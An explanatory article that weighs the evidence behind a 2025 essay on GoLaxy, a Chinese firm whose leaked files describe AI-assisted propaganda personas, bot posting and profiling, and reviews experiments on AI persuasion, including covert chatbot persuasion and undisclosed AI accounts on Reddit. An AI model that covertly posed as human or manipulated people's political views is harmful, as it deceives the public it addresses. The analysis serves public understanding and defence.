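# "The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived": Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson's 2025 Essay and Its Evidence

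## Who wrote the essay, and what does it argue?

*The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* is a guest essay by Brett J. Goldstein and Brett V. Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University. The New York Times published it on 5 August 2025, and The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted it in full. The essay is about influence operations, which are organised, usually covert efforts by a state or its agents to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. Goldstein and Benson argue that a Beijing company called GoLaxy already runs such operations with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, and that the United States needs to organise a defence. Their evidence is a 399-page cache of GoLaxy's internal files, nearly all in Mandarin, which Vanderbilt released that September.

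Goldstein and Benson think generative AI can merge two older devices, the persona and the bot network, so that every account in a network can hold a conversation. A persona is a fake online identity that tries to pass as a real person. A bot network is a group of fake accounts that software runs, wholly or partly, from one place. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" behind much of the Russian activity around the 2016 American election, largely kept the two apart. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown researcher who studied its output, said in a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues' *The GoLaxy Revelations* (2025), that the agency used simple automated accounts separately from the young employees who posted all day as invented Americans and sometimes got the slang wrong.

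### The authors and the leaked files

Goldstein is a computer scientist who has worked mostly on data problems for public agencies. He led predictive analytics for the Chicago police, became the city's first chief data officer, and later directed the Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon, according to InfoconDB's *Brett Goldstein*. He now leads the Wicked Problems Lab at Vanderbilt's Institute of National Security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, heads the institute. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced the lab in February of that year as a source of position papers for policymakers, about two months before the GoLaxy files reached Goldstein.

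Benson is a political scientist at the same university. He studies military alliances, deterrence and relations between China and Taiwan, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *Our Community*. He has lived in Taiwan and, unlike Goldstein, reads Mandarin. He says influence operations were not his field.

The account of the leak comes mainly from Goldstein and Benson themselves. Goldstein told reporters that a security researcher sent him a link in April 2025, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). He at first took the files for spam, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. After checking the link for malware, he opened it in an isolated virtual environment and found PDFs he could not read. He noticed technical schematics and grids of faces, including those of members of the US Congress. He did not want to give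 the material to a commercial chatbot, so he set up a language model on a network he controlled and spent the night translating the files in chunks.

Benson was slower to take an interest. He told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he had worried about a scam or a file that would wreck his computer, and that he first thought the material probably did not deserve much more of their time. He changed his mind after reading it, particularly a strategy paper with open references to informational warfare against Taiwan and the United States. The two men later concluded that a disgruntled employee had leaked the collection. They also combed GoLaxy's website before telling anyone about the material. This proved prudent, because when The New York Times asked the company for comment, pages began to disappear, including a section on its government relationships.

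### GoLaxy and its denials

GoLaxy, or Zhongke Tianji in Chinese, advertises itself as a firm that gathers data and analyses public sentiment for Chinese companies and the government. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) places it in a large for-profit "public sentiment" industry in China and advises against treating it as an outlier. A research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body directly under China's State Council, founded the company in 2010. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) identifies the founder as the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology. In 2021 GoLaxy took funding from Sugon, a Beijing supercomputing company that the Pentagon has flagged as a Chinese military affiliate.

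Corporate records suggest closer ties than Goldstein and Benson reported. The Wire China examined the records after the essay appeared and found that Sugon is GoLaxy's largest shareholder, that the Institute of Computing Technology holds 20 per cent through an asset-management arm, and that government entities beneficially own almost a third of the firm. Wang Huarong, a Sugon vice-president, was still GoLaxy's president in August 2024.

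Goldstein and Benson call GoLaxy "state-aligned" and concede that nobody has publicly confirmed formal government control. They infer a close relationship from the company's founding and funding, and from claims in its own files that it has worked with top-level intelligence, party and military bodies. Benson has said that while reading he found it hard to tell whether GoLaxy was exaggerating those connections. American officials went further in a separate New York Times news report, *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), saying that Beijing may not direct the firm day to day but the Communist Party has ultimate control over it. Vanderbilt University's podcast page about the discovery, *AI, Propaganda and Democracy*, uses the looser term "state-sponsored" instead of "state-aligned".

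The essay includes GoLaxy's denials of nearly all of these claims. A representative said the company focuses on business intelligence, has not developed a bot network or psychological profiling tools aimed at individuals, and is not under the authority of any government agency or organisation. In a written statement, GoLaxy also denied giving technical support to activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It said it had not collected data targeting US officials.

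GoLaxy's statement on this last point, as quoted by The New York Times, is narrower than the essay's paraphrase. GoLaxy said its products draw mostly on openly available data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That could be true even if the company collected politicians' public posts along with everyone else's. In the same statement, GoLaxy described itself as a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no government affiliation, which is hard to reconcile with a state institute's one-fifth stake.

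### The argument in seven steps

Goldstein and Benson wrote for a newspaper and did not number their premises. Laid out in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Russia's attempts to interfere in the American elections of 2016 and 2020 were crude. They relied on generic bot messages, poor content and mass targeting, and "probably had limited impact". This is outside background, for which the essay cites no source. "Generic" also fits the automated accounts better than the hand-run personas that DiResta describes, some of which gathered several hundred thousand followers.

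2. Generative AI, once someone joins it to large stores of personal data, lifts the old limits on cost, quality and targeting. Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he would sort people into clusters by ten or twenty variables (white, male, Midwestern, a certain income) and that this counted as good enough. A language model can write for one person at a time and needs no office full of staff. In the essay this is an inference from what the technology can do. Benson has since tied it to the leak, saying in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* that the discovery "showed those limits no longer apply". That is a bolder claim, since it holds only if GoLaxy's system works as the company describes it.

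3. GoLaxy has built such a system. It mines social media continually and compiles psychological profiles, which record a person's inferred values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and weak points. It then fits messages to each profile and sends them out through personas that like posts, leave comments and adapt to replies while avoiding detection. Most of this comes from the documents. The generative part is at least partly inference: Goldstein told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the files show "traditional" neural networks, an older kind of AI, and that he and Benson extrapolated a move to generative models from partnerships with Sugon and the AI developer DeepSeek that they found on the company's website. He called it "a potential path". The essay mentions both partners, but under the heading of GoLaxy's ties to the state, and a reader would not guess how much of the technical picture depends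 on them.

4. GoLaxy has already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In Hong Kong, according to the documents, it picked out thousands of participants and opinion leaders from 180,000 Twitter accounts during the fight over the 2020 national security law, then used fake profiles to "correct" views it disliked. For Taiwan's 2024 election the verbs are weaker. GoLaxy "suggested" ways to undermine the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes China's claims to the island, "recommended" bot networks and "most likely supplied" information on political trends. The deepfakes that the essay mentions in the same passage were the work of unnamed "China-aligned groups". So the documents are the basis for both cases, but what the essay reports from Taiwan is preparation and advice.

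5. The company may be preparing to do the same in the United States. The documents supply one fact here, that GoLaxy has assembled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The intention is inference, and the authors flag it: GoLaxy's active deployments "appear" to stop at the Indo-Pacific, and an American campaign is "possible" if the company goes on building dossiers. Goldstein has since said that he cannot tell what it collects on the Americans in its files.

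6. The danger lies in stealth, scale and speed, and open societies are especially exposed because free debate gives a disguised speaker somewhere to speak. This step is argument, with no document behind it. Goldstein and Benson place it under gray-zone conflict, the term for hostile action by a state that stays below the level of open war. Benson later explained to Rozenshtein why he considers this form of it worse than most. When China seizes a fishing boat in the Taiwan Strait, the incident happens and the two sides find a way out of it, whereas an influence operation never stops and wears the defender down. The essay also asserts that AI-generated content can spread through whole populations "with minimal resistance", a claim about effect for which it offers no evidence. Asked that October how good GoLaxy is at its job, Benson called it "the $60 million question".

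7. A coordinated response is therefore essential, with work for academic researchers, the US government and private companies. This is a policy judgement. It needs the danger to be real and also needs the proposed measures to be capable of reducing it, which the essay takes for granted.

The essay is more careful than its title, though a quick reader could miss this. Right after describing AI personas that chat with their targets, Goldstein and Benson make their largest concession, that "the documents offered no specific examples of these conversations". They had only an account of how the technology tailors content. The gap matters because they say conversation that adapts to the individual is what separates GoLaxy from the Russian bots of 2016, and this is what would make the era new.

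A few paragraphs earlier, however, Goldstein and Benson make the essay's strongest claim, that AI-driven propaganda is no longer hypothetical but "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". Taken literally, the last part means that the methods of manipulation have changed, and it leaves open whether anyone's opinion has. Many readers will have missed this distinction. "Operational" is harder to defend. For it to be true in the sense the title implies, the system at work in Hong Kong or Taiwan has to be the AI-driven one from the third step. The essay reports fake profiles in Hong Kong and recommendations in Taiwan, but it does not attribute any AI-written posts to the company in either place.

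## Do the GoLaxy documents bear out the essay?

The 399 leaked pages, written by GoLaxy's staff, contain sales pitches, research proposals, software specifications, work plans, a table of sales targets and at least one finished report on public opinion in Taiwan. Most of the documents are undated. According to The New York Times, most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and the employee who leaked the files was apparently unhappy about pay and working conditions. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) put the collection online on 8 September 2025, a month after the essay appeared, so readers had no way to check the essay until then.

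How well each document supports the essay depends partly on what kind of document it is. A specification describes software someone plans to build, and a proposal describes what someone hopes to find out. A pitch is harder to judge, because a team asking for money has reason to oversell what it has and to stress what it still lacks. Many of the pages are slide images with no searchable text. The list of American politicians seems to be among them, and the public knows about it from reporters' and researchers' descriptions.

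### The pitch for GoPro

GoLaxy calls its "Smart Propaganda System" GoPro. The fullest account of it is in two scripts that GoLaxy's team wrote for presentations, apparently to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The speaker in one of them represents a laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology. Mareike Ohlberg, who wrote the German Marshall Fund report on the industry, thinks GoLaxy serves as the commercial interface for a team of researchers there, which would explain the choice of speaker. Both scripts treat Hong Kong's national security law as recent, so they probably date from about 2020.

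The team claims four functions for GoPro:

- **Monitoring debate.** The software collects material from eight million sources, including news outlets, social networks and messaging services, and sorts out each day's main political events in places such as Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. It also records which media and people are involved and what position they take.
- **Choosing targets.** It looks for the people and organisations behind an event and describes their habits, political leanings and opinions.
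- **Drafting content.** It can continue a passage that the user has begun, suggest source material, rewrite a draft in several versions with the same meaning, and put together longer articles.
- **Posting.** From a single console, an operator can publish, comment and repost in bulk through fake accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms.

The two scripts differ on how much of this existed. In one, the team says that government bodies have already deployed parts of GoPro, and it names the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and front-line units of the Strategic Support Force. At the time, that force handled cyber and information warfare for the Chinese military. In the other script, a team of about 50 people has no state project or funding yet and has taken only "the first step of a long march".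 It has raised several hundred bot accounts and is still developing a demonstration system.

Both could be true if the parts in use were the monitoring tools, which are much closer to GoLaxy's ordinary business. The GoPro group's plan for 2021 somewhat supports this guess. It sets aside 2020 and 2021 for "internal development" and leaves the search for core users to 2022 and 2023. It assigns one person to raising accounts, which it marks as still in incubation. But the files also include a short technical note from 23 November 2020 on dividing posting jobs among the bots, so the team was doing practical work on bot posting too.

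Several hundred accounts is a modest number. But Goldstein and Benson write in *The GoLaxy Documents*, the web page that introduces the archive, that GoLaxy "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale", and in the essay they call the scale unprecedented. For comparison, Ohlberg cites, without vouching for the figure, an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on that platform. GoLaxy does collect data on a very large scale, if its files are right. The Times found a claim that the company takes in 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, along with millions of posts from X.

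### Hong Kong: a campaign or a demonstration?

The essay presents its Hong Kong case as fact, but the figures come from GoLaxy's pitch. According to the pitch, the software picked out more than 3,000 main participants and more than 100 opinion leaders from the 180,000 Twitter users the team was monitoring. One script adds that once GoPro has locked on to its targets, it quickly hits back at their falsehoods and sets the record straight.

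Chinese verbs have no tense, so that sentence could describe something the team did or something the product can do. Given the context, I think the second reading is more likely, but the difference is important enough to point out the ambiguity.

The team introduces the law by "taking … as an example" in the part of the talk about choosing targets. Neither script includes a post, a count of posts or any result in Hong Kong. In the other script, the team goes no further than supplying "precise targets" for guiding opinion. The only effect the team claims is "a certain political effect" in "relevant state departments". On a plain reading, these departments are GoLaxy's customers in the Chinese government.

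Some evidence points the other way. In the script that names clients, GoLaxy also claims to have supported their "opinion guidance" on Hong Kong, which goes beyond monitoring. New York Times reporters who reviewed the files wrote that GoLaxy spread narratives playing down dissent over the law. They also described an effort to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy through fake Facebook accounts. In the pitch, Musk's remarks appear only as an example of how to use Western voices to counter Western criticism, so the evidence for the Facebook accounts is secondhand.

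In an undated set of slides on "next steps", the team proposes to raise "a batch of accounts" for Hong Kong's legislative election and to post "rational" comments beneath anti-China accounts to split their followers. The comments would come from "human plus algorithm". The team also admits that it lacks special data and real settings to work in, and that its analysis has too little depth and inside knowledge. GoLaxy clearly wanted to run covert operations in Hong Kong and claimed to have the accounts for them, but the pitch does not establish that the company ran the operation described in the essay.

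### Taiwan: a report and a very large database

The documents include a finished piece of work on Taiwan, GoLaxy's *Taiwan Online Public Opinion Weekly Report*, which covers 25 November to 1 December 2023, about six weeks before the presidential election. It counts 634,448 items, of which 94,791 are posts and the rest are reactions such as likes, shares and comments. The analysts follow the three main camps through the week. They find, for instance, that the opposition Kuomintang's proposal to let mainland Chinese students work in Taiwan was unpopular, with only 6 per cent of the reaction positive.

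The report ends with four recommendations. Three concern monitoring and preparing for events, including a victory by the Democratic Progressive Party. The last advises "our side" to mobilise a *wangjun* (网军), literally a "cyber army", against the ruling party's portrayal of the Kuomintang as selling out Taiwan. The essay says GoLaxy recommended "bot networks". That is a possible translation, but the word also covers organised human commenters, and the recommendation mentions neither GoPro nor AI. The Times more carefully wrote that GoLaxy recommended messages for "the company or others" to push. It is unknown whether anyone took the advice.

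In another respect, the essay understates what the files contain. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group that studies Chinese influence operations, found a database in them with 170 detailed dossiers on Taiwanese politicians and about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. GoLaxy says its products rely mainly on open data, but a population register is a large exception. Another project aimed to sort the people in at least 50,000 news articles into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 in each group.

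The same analysis found the closest match to the essay's conversing personas, a project for at least 100 virtual characters who would speak Mandarin, English and Hoklo, often called Taiwanese. Press accounts differ on whether the characters exist. The Taipei Times wrote that GoLaxy had created them, while The Online Citizen described a plan to generate them. The Online Citizen's version seems more likely, because a round minimum looks more like a target in a project brief than a count of finished work. Both outlets also describe the interactions as scripted, which falls some way short of adapting to a target in real time.

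### Psychological profiles and generative AI

GoLaxy's plan for profiling Hong Kong is rather ordinary, in that an advertising firm might keep much the same records. The team wanted to profile 200,000 of the city's estimated 750,000 Twitter users, and had so far identified about 170,000 accounts that were probably from Hong Kong. Each profile would hold account information plus sex, age, occupation, location and education. The design for a related module that analyses groups of accounts adds fields such as email address, birthday and follower count, with statistics on activity, keywords and topics.

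The essay's psychological profiles are more intimate, and some elements of them appear in the files. In the pitch, the team says GoPro can describe individuals' political leanings and opinions, and claims a preliminary ability to do "group psychological profiling". A longer strategy paper proposes research into psychological weak points and cites Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, as a precedent. But the Hong Kong plan and the module design, which list the data the developers would store, have no field for emotions or vulnerabilities.

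The gap is similar with generative AI. The essay is right that GoLaxy was working on software that generates text, and the company started well before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But the team presents its tools, which continue a passage or rewrite a draft, as help for a human writer. DeepSeek-R1, which the essay names, appeared in January 2025, after the dates the Times gives for most of the dated files. The evidence that GoLaxy used it comes from the company's website. The Record described DeepSeek as powering the personas, but the 2020 pitch cannot support that because it predates the model.

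### The United States and the number 117

A GoLaxy specification dated 6 March 2024 describes an "analysis and monitoring system" that includes a template for following that year's American presidential election. Some requirements were still undecided. The dashboard would show primary results and the election calendar from ABC News, campaign finance data from the Federal Election Commission, polls, betting odds and topics of online discussion. It would show in red any part of a party's platform that concerned China or China's national security. After the vote, it would track the order in which foreign leaders congratulated the winner. The developers planned to use Wikidata, a public database, for biographies.

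An intelligence analyst could use all of this, and a newspaper could use much of it. The system has six modules, for searching, following topics, analysis, reports, data collection and administration, and none of them posts anything. Monitoring is also the first stage of GoPro, so the dashboard is compatible with the essay's suggestion that GoLaxy was positioning itself for operations in America. But the dashboard is weak evidence for that suggestion, because a company that only sold analysis would want one too.

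The essay's best-known detail about the United States is that GoLaxy had profiles of "at least 117 members" of Congress. Other accounts of the same files differ. Defense One wrote of at least 117 sitting lawmakers, and The Record of at least 117 Republican members. The Times reported 117 "current and former" members and noted that all the representatives listed were Republicans, but thought GoLaxy had probably collected information on Democrats too. The Online Citizen, relaying Doublethink Lab's analysis, wrote that the election template covers all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023.

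It would be quite a coincidence if GoLaxy had profiled exactly 117 members and also used data on the 117th Congress. A translation error is a simpler explanation, since only a couple of characters separate "117 members" from "members of the 117th" in Chinese. The Times's phrase "current and former" also fits this explanation, because some members of that Congress had left by 2025. The all-Republican list fits badly, unless the slide shows only a sample. Doublethink Lab's reading therefore seems more likely, but the question remains open until someone presents the original slide and its wording. If that reading is right, GoLaxy had files on more than 500 members, and the list covered the whole legislature, with no sign that anyone had singled out particular politicians.

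The Times found nothing in the files to show how detailed the data on American politicians was or what GoLaxy did with it. Former US officials told the paper they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy influence operation in the United States.

### What outsiders have been able to confirm

GoLaxy's ties to the Chinese state are the best-supported part of the essay's account. A project overview in the files names the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Taiwan Affairs Office, a science commission of the Central Military Commission and Unit 61716, a military unit that runs psychological operations against Taiwan, according to The Online Citizen. There is also evidence from outside the files, which matters because a company can invent clients in a sales document. Former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence. The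 Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists among GoLaxy's customers Communist Party cyberspace offices in Tibet and Qinghai and an anonymous "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence bodies often use in procurement records. GoLaxy removed pages from its website, including a blog post about pitching its AI tools to senior police and security officials, Defense One reported.

Some of the work was different. One form in the files is a request to monitor coups, terrorism, border clashes and policy changes that might affect Chinese-funded projects in countries such as Pakistan, Iraq and Nigeria. This is close to the business intelligence that GoLaxy says it provides.

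There is much less evidence of fake accounts in use. Doublethink Lab confidently attributes four social media accounts to GoLaxy, partly because company engineers whose names and photographs appear in the files had followed or befriended two of them. One was still active when the group published its analysis. The attribution is evidence against GoLaxy's denial that it built a bot network, but four accounts are too few to show how large the network was or what it achieved. Ohlberg, drawing on the same research, writes that the accounts are at an early stage and do not yet appear to take part in sophisticated campaigns. She finds that fully autonomous systems are still largely in testing and that most products in the industry depend on human operators. The Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

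Goldstein and Benson have kept to their original reading. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, a policy paper on another Chinese company, Benson and Goldstein (2026) write that the files revealed GoLaxy using its profiles to "engage and manipulate targets through adaptable AI personas". In the same passage they say only that the firm "claims to have worked for" Chinese intelligence and the military. The statement about personas needs more caution than the one about clients, because former officials have backed the claim about clients, whereas nobody has produced a conversation between an AI persona and a target.

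Ohlberg's wider research makes GoLaxy look less exceptional than the essay does, which is in some ways more worrying. Since 2016, when Beijing made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to online anger, thousands of offices have bought monitoring services, and many firms compete to supply them. Some also sell systems for managing paid or volunteer commenters. According to a press report quoted in Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025), sales targets and competitive bids shape Chinese propaganda as much as ideology does. GoLaxy's files include a 2020 sales target of 42 million yuan for its security business, split among five salespeople, three of whom it had yet to hire.

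Most of these firms work mainly inside China, where the authorities can censor whatever the firms' commenters fail to drown out. They have no such help abroad, and GoLaxy's files record trouble creating Facebook personas and a lack of money. Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease the long-standing shortage of staff who write foreign languages well. She also warns against dismissing the cruder networks, which can already flood a discussion at a sensitive moment or report a critic's posts in bulk.

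## Can propaganda of this kind change what people think?

Goldstein and Benson infer the effect of AI propaganda on its audience mostly from what the technology can do. Nobody has found a measurement in GoLaxy's files showing that public opinion changed. But researchers have tested AI persuasion in large experiments, and the results are relevant to the stealth, personalisation and scale that the essay's argument relies on.

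### How persuasive AI is in conversation

In experiments, people who discuss politics with a language model often shift their views, which supports the essay on one point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The models moved ratings about 14 points further than a neutral chat did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research.

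Most of the models' advantage seems to come from volume. They answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. GoLaxy's personas would face similar limits, because an account that answers every comment within a second with 300 words of facts will not pass for a person for long. A persona that passes for human has to give up much of what makes AI unusually persuasive, but it could still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, and one operator could run thousands of such personas.

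Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims a model made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell when a model made false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but a propagandist has no reason to give that instruction.

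The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, 1.9 points of the initial 12.9 remained. People also seem harder to sway on candidates than on a policy they may have thought little about. In a study by Lin and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a chat of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100.

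Even so, that is more than political advertisements usually achieve, and the models are improving. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the advertisements.

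### What a personal profile adds

The essay relies heavily on GoLaxy's psychological profiles, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support this emphasis. Its 900 participants were assigned to short debates against either another person or GPT-4, and some of the opponents received demographic information about the participant. In debates where the AI and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. It raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 26 to 161 per cent).

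But this compares a human with GPT-4 when it had the information, so it mixes the benefit of tailoring with whatever advantage GPT-4 had anyway. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. The original article reported that difference as statistically significant. In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) then reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is no longer significant: a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds, with an interval from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase. They attribute the lack of significance partly to the small number of people in each of the study's 12 conditions.

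A much larger study gives a tighter answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They tried three ways of personalising:

- putting the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons they gave for it, into the model's instructions;
- training the model on conversations labelled with such opinions and nine demographic and political facts;
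- using a second model, trained on the same kinds of data, to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence did more, raising its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Salvi and colleagues' interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit from targeting, and their 81.2 per cent figure does not measure that benefit. Other work also points to a small benefit. Argyle (2025) found little evidence that targeted messages did much better than a single generic one, and *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an earlier experiment with GPT-4, found no advantage. One likely reason,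 at least in conversation, is that people volunteer their objections as they go, so the model can adapt without prior information about them.

The essay's version of personalisation is harder to rule out, because it concerns emotions and weak points, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues used demographics, politics and stated opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research as conflicting and cites a 2024 experiment by Matz and colleagues, in which messages that AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their null result, which came from prompting one model, GPT-4, in one way, did not show that tailoring cannot work.

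A profile may also be more useful for deciding whom to approach than what to tell them. These experiments cannot test that, because the researchers recruited the participants themselves.

### Does it help if nobody notices?

A persona hides that it is a machine, and it may also hide that it is trying to persuade. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested the first kind of disguise in an experiment with 5,198 people. A chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that American states charge their residents. It told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human. The difference in persuasive effect between the two groups was 0.00 points on a five-point scale straight afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later, both well within the margin of error. Posing as human did not make the arguments more persuasive in this experiment, though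 it may help an account stay online or get people to listen in the first place.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the second kind. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

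Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the shifts were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

Two months of hidden argument persuaded people far less than one open conversation did. This fits poorly with the essay's picture of slow, unnoticed manipulation and with Benson's point about wearing the defender down. Part of the reason may be that people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so the hidden arguments may have been rare rather than weak. A covert persuader would still have a problem, because raising the subject too often would reveal the manipulation.

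The experiment is a less direct test of what GoLaxy proposed. Its participants used a single chatbot for their own purposes, with no audience. A crowd of fake accounts can raise a subject uninvited, reply to one another and keep going for years. But people can scroll past strangers and have less reason to trust them than an assistant they use every day.

Researchers tested something closer to GoLaxy's personas in a field experiment on Reddit, where undisclosed AI accounts debated real users of the forum r/ChangeMyView. They summarized it in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The experiment ended after an ethical backlash, according to *How Far Did They Go?*, a later analysis of the accounts' comments. People post on that forum because they want others to challenge their opinions, so even a large effect there would be a poor guide to how people react elsewhere.

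### More propaganda, about as persuasive as before

The best evidence on scale comes from a real Russian operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a network spreading pro-Kremlin stories. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from other sites. On 20 September they began rewriting the copied articles with an OpenAI model. Researchers can date the change quite precisely because some of the model's notes to its users ended up in the published text. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump, in line with the instructions.

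Wack and colleagues compared articles from before and after the switch, drawing on 22,889 published between April and November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of topics. They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

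AI let the operators publish far more without an obvious loss of quality, which supports part of the essay's argument about cost. It did not make the propaganda more convincing. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have changed at the site at the same time. Their survey also measured the reactions of paid participants rather than those of the site's readers.

The AI-written articles were also probably less important than a smaller number of carefully invented stories. The articles seem to have made the site look real so that it could pass off the invented stories as news. One of these, a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress.

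### What limited Russia in 2016?

The essay's opening contrast depends on the idea that Russia's earlier campaigns fell short because they were crude. Those campaigns were large. At its height, the Internet Research Agency's American operation published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with a staff of 400, and it reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

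Reach on that scale can be misleading. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied exposure to the agency's posts on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and that they detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

This supports the essay's view that Russia's interference probably achieved little, at least on Twitter. It gives less support to the essay's explanation, because if most of the posts went to a tiny minority of users, better writing would mainly have improved what that minority read. Schroeder and colleagues are closer to the essay's view. They think the episode illustrates how an operation run by hand is limited in cost, pace and the number of things it can try, and that AI can help overcome those limits. They also point out that Russia wanted to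 spread uncertainty and distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

### The delivery problem

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, accepts that in a controlled conversation, AI can shift attitudes more than traditional advertisements do. But he argues that the step from there to deciding elections "still has to clear the delivery problem — and nobody has" (quoted in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*). Participants in an experiment read the message because they are paid to, whereas other people have to come across it and give it some attention before it can have any effect.

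In 2025, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages. From this and similar trials, they estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

The assumptions behind AI's apparent advantage favour the chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would be as effective in the real world as in their survey, while advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of their measured effect, the lowest figure suggested by any of the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median figure of 14 per cent, the same calculation gives about $7 per voter for advertisements.

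The effect on a whole population is easy to work out in a simplified case:

*average shift = effect on each person reached × share of the population reached*

If a campaign moves the people it reaches by 1 point on a 100-point scale, and it reaches 2 per cent of the population, the population average moves by 0.02 points. An effect of 13 points, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured straight after a conversation, would move the average by 0.26 points. The 1.9 points that remained months later would move it by about 0.04.

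These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows what share of a population GoLaxy could reach. Someone can also move from 30 to 40 on an opinion scale and still vote the same way. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can have sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always occur together, so neither reliably predicts the other.

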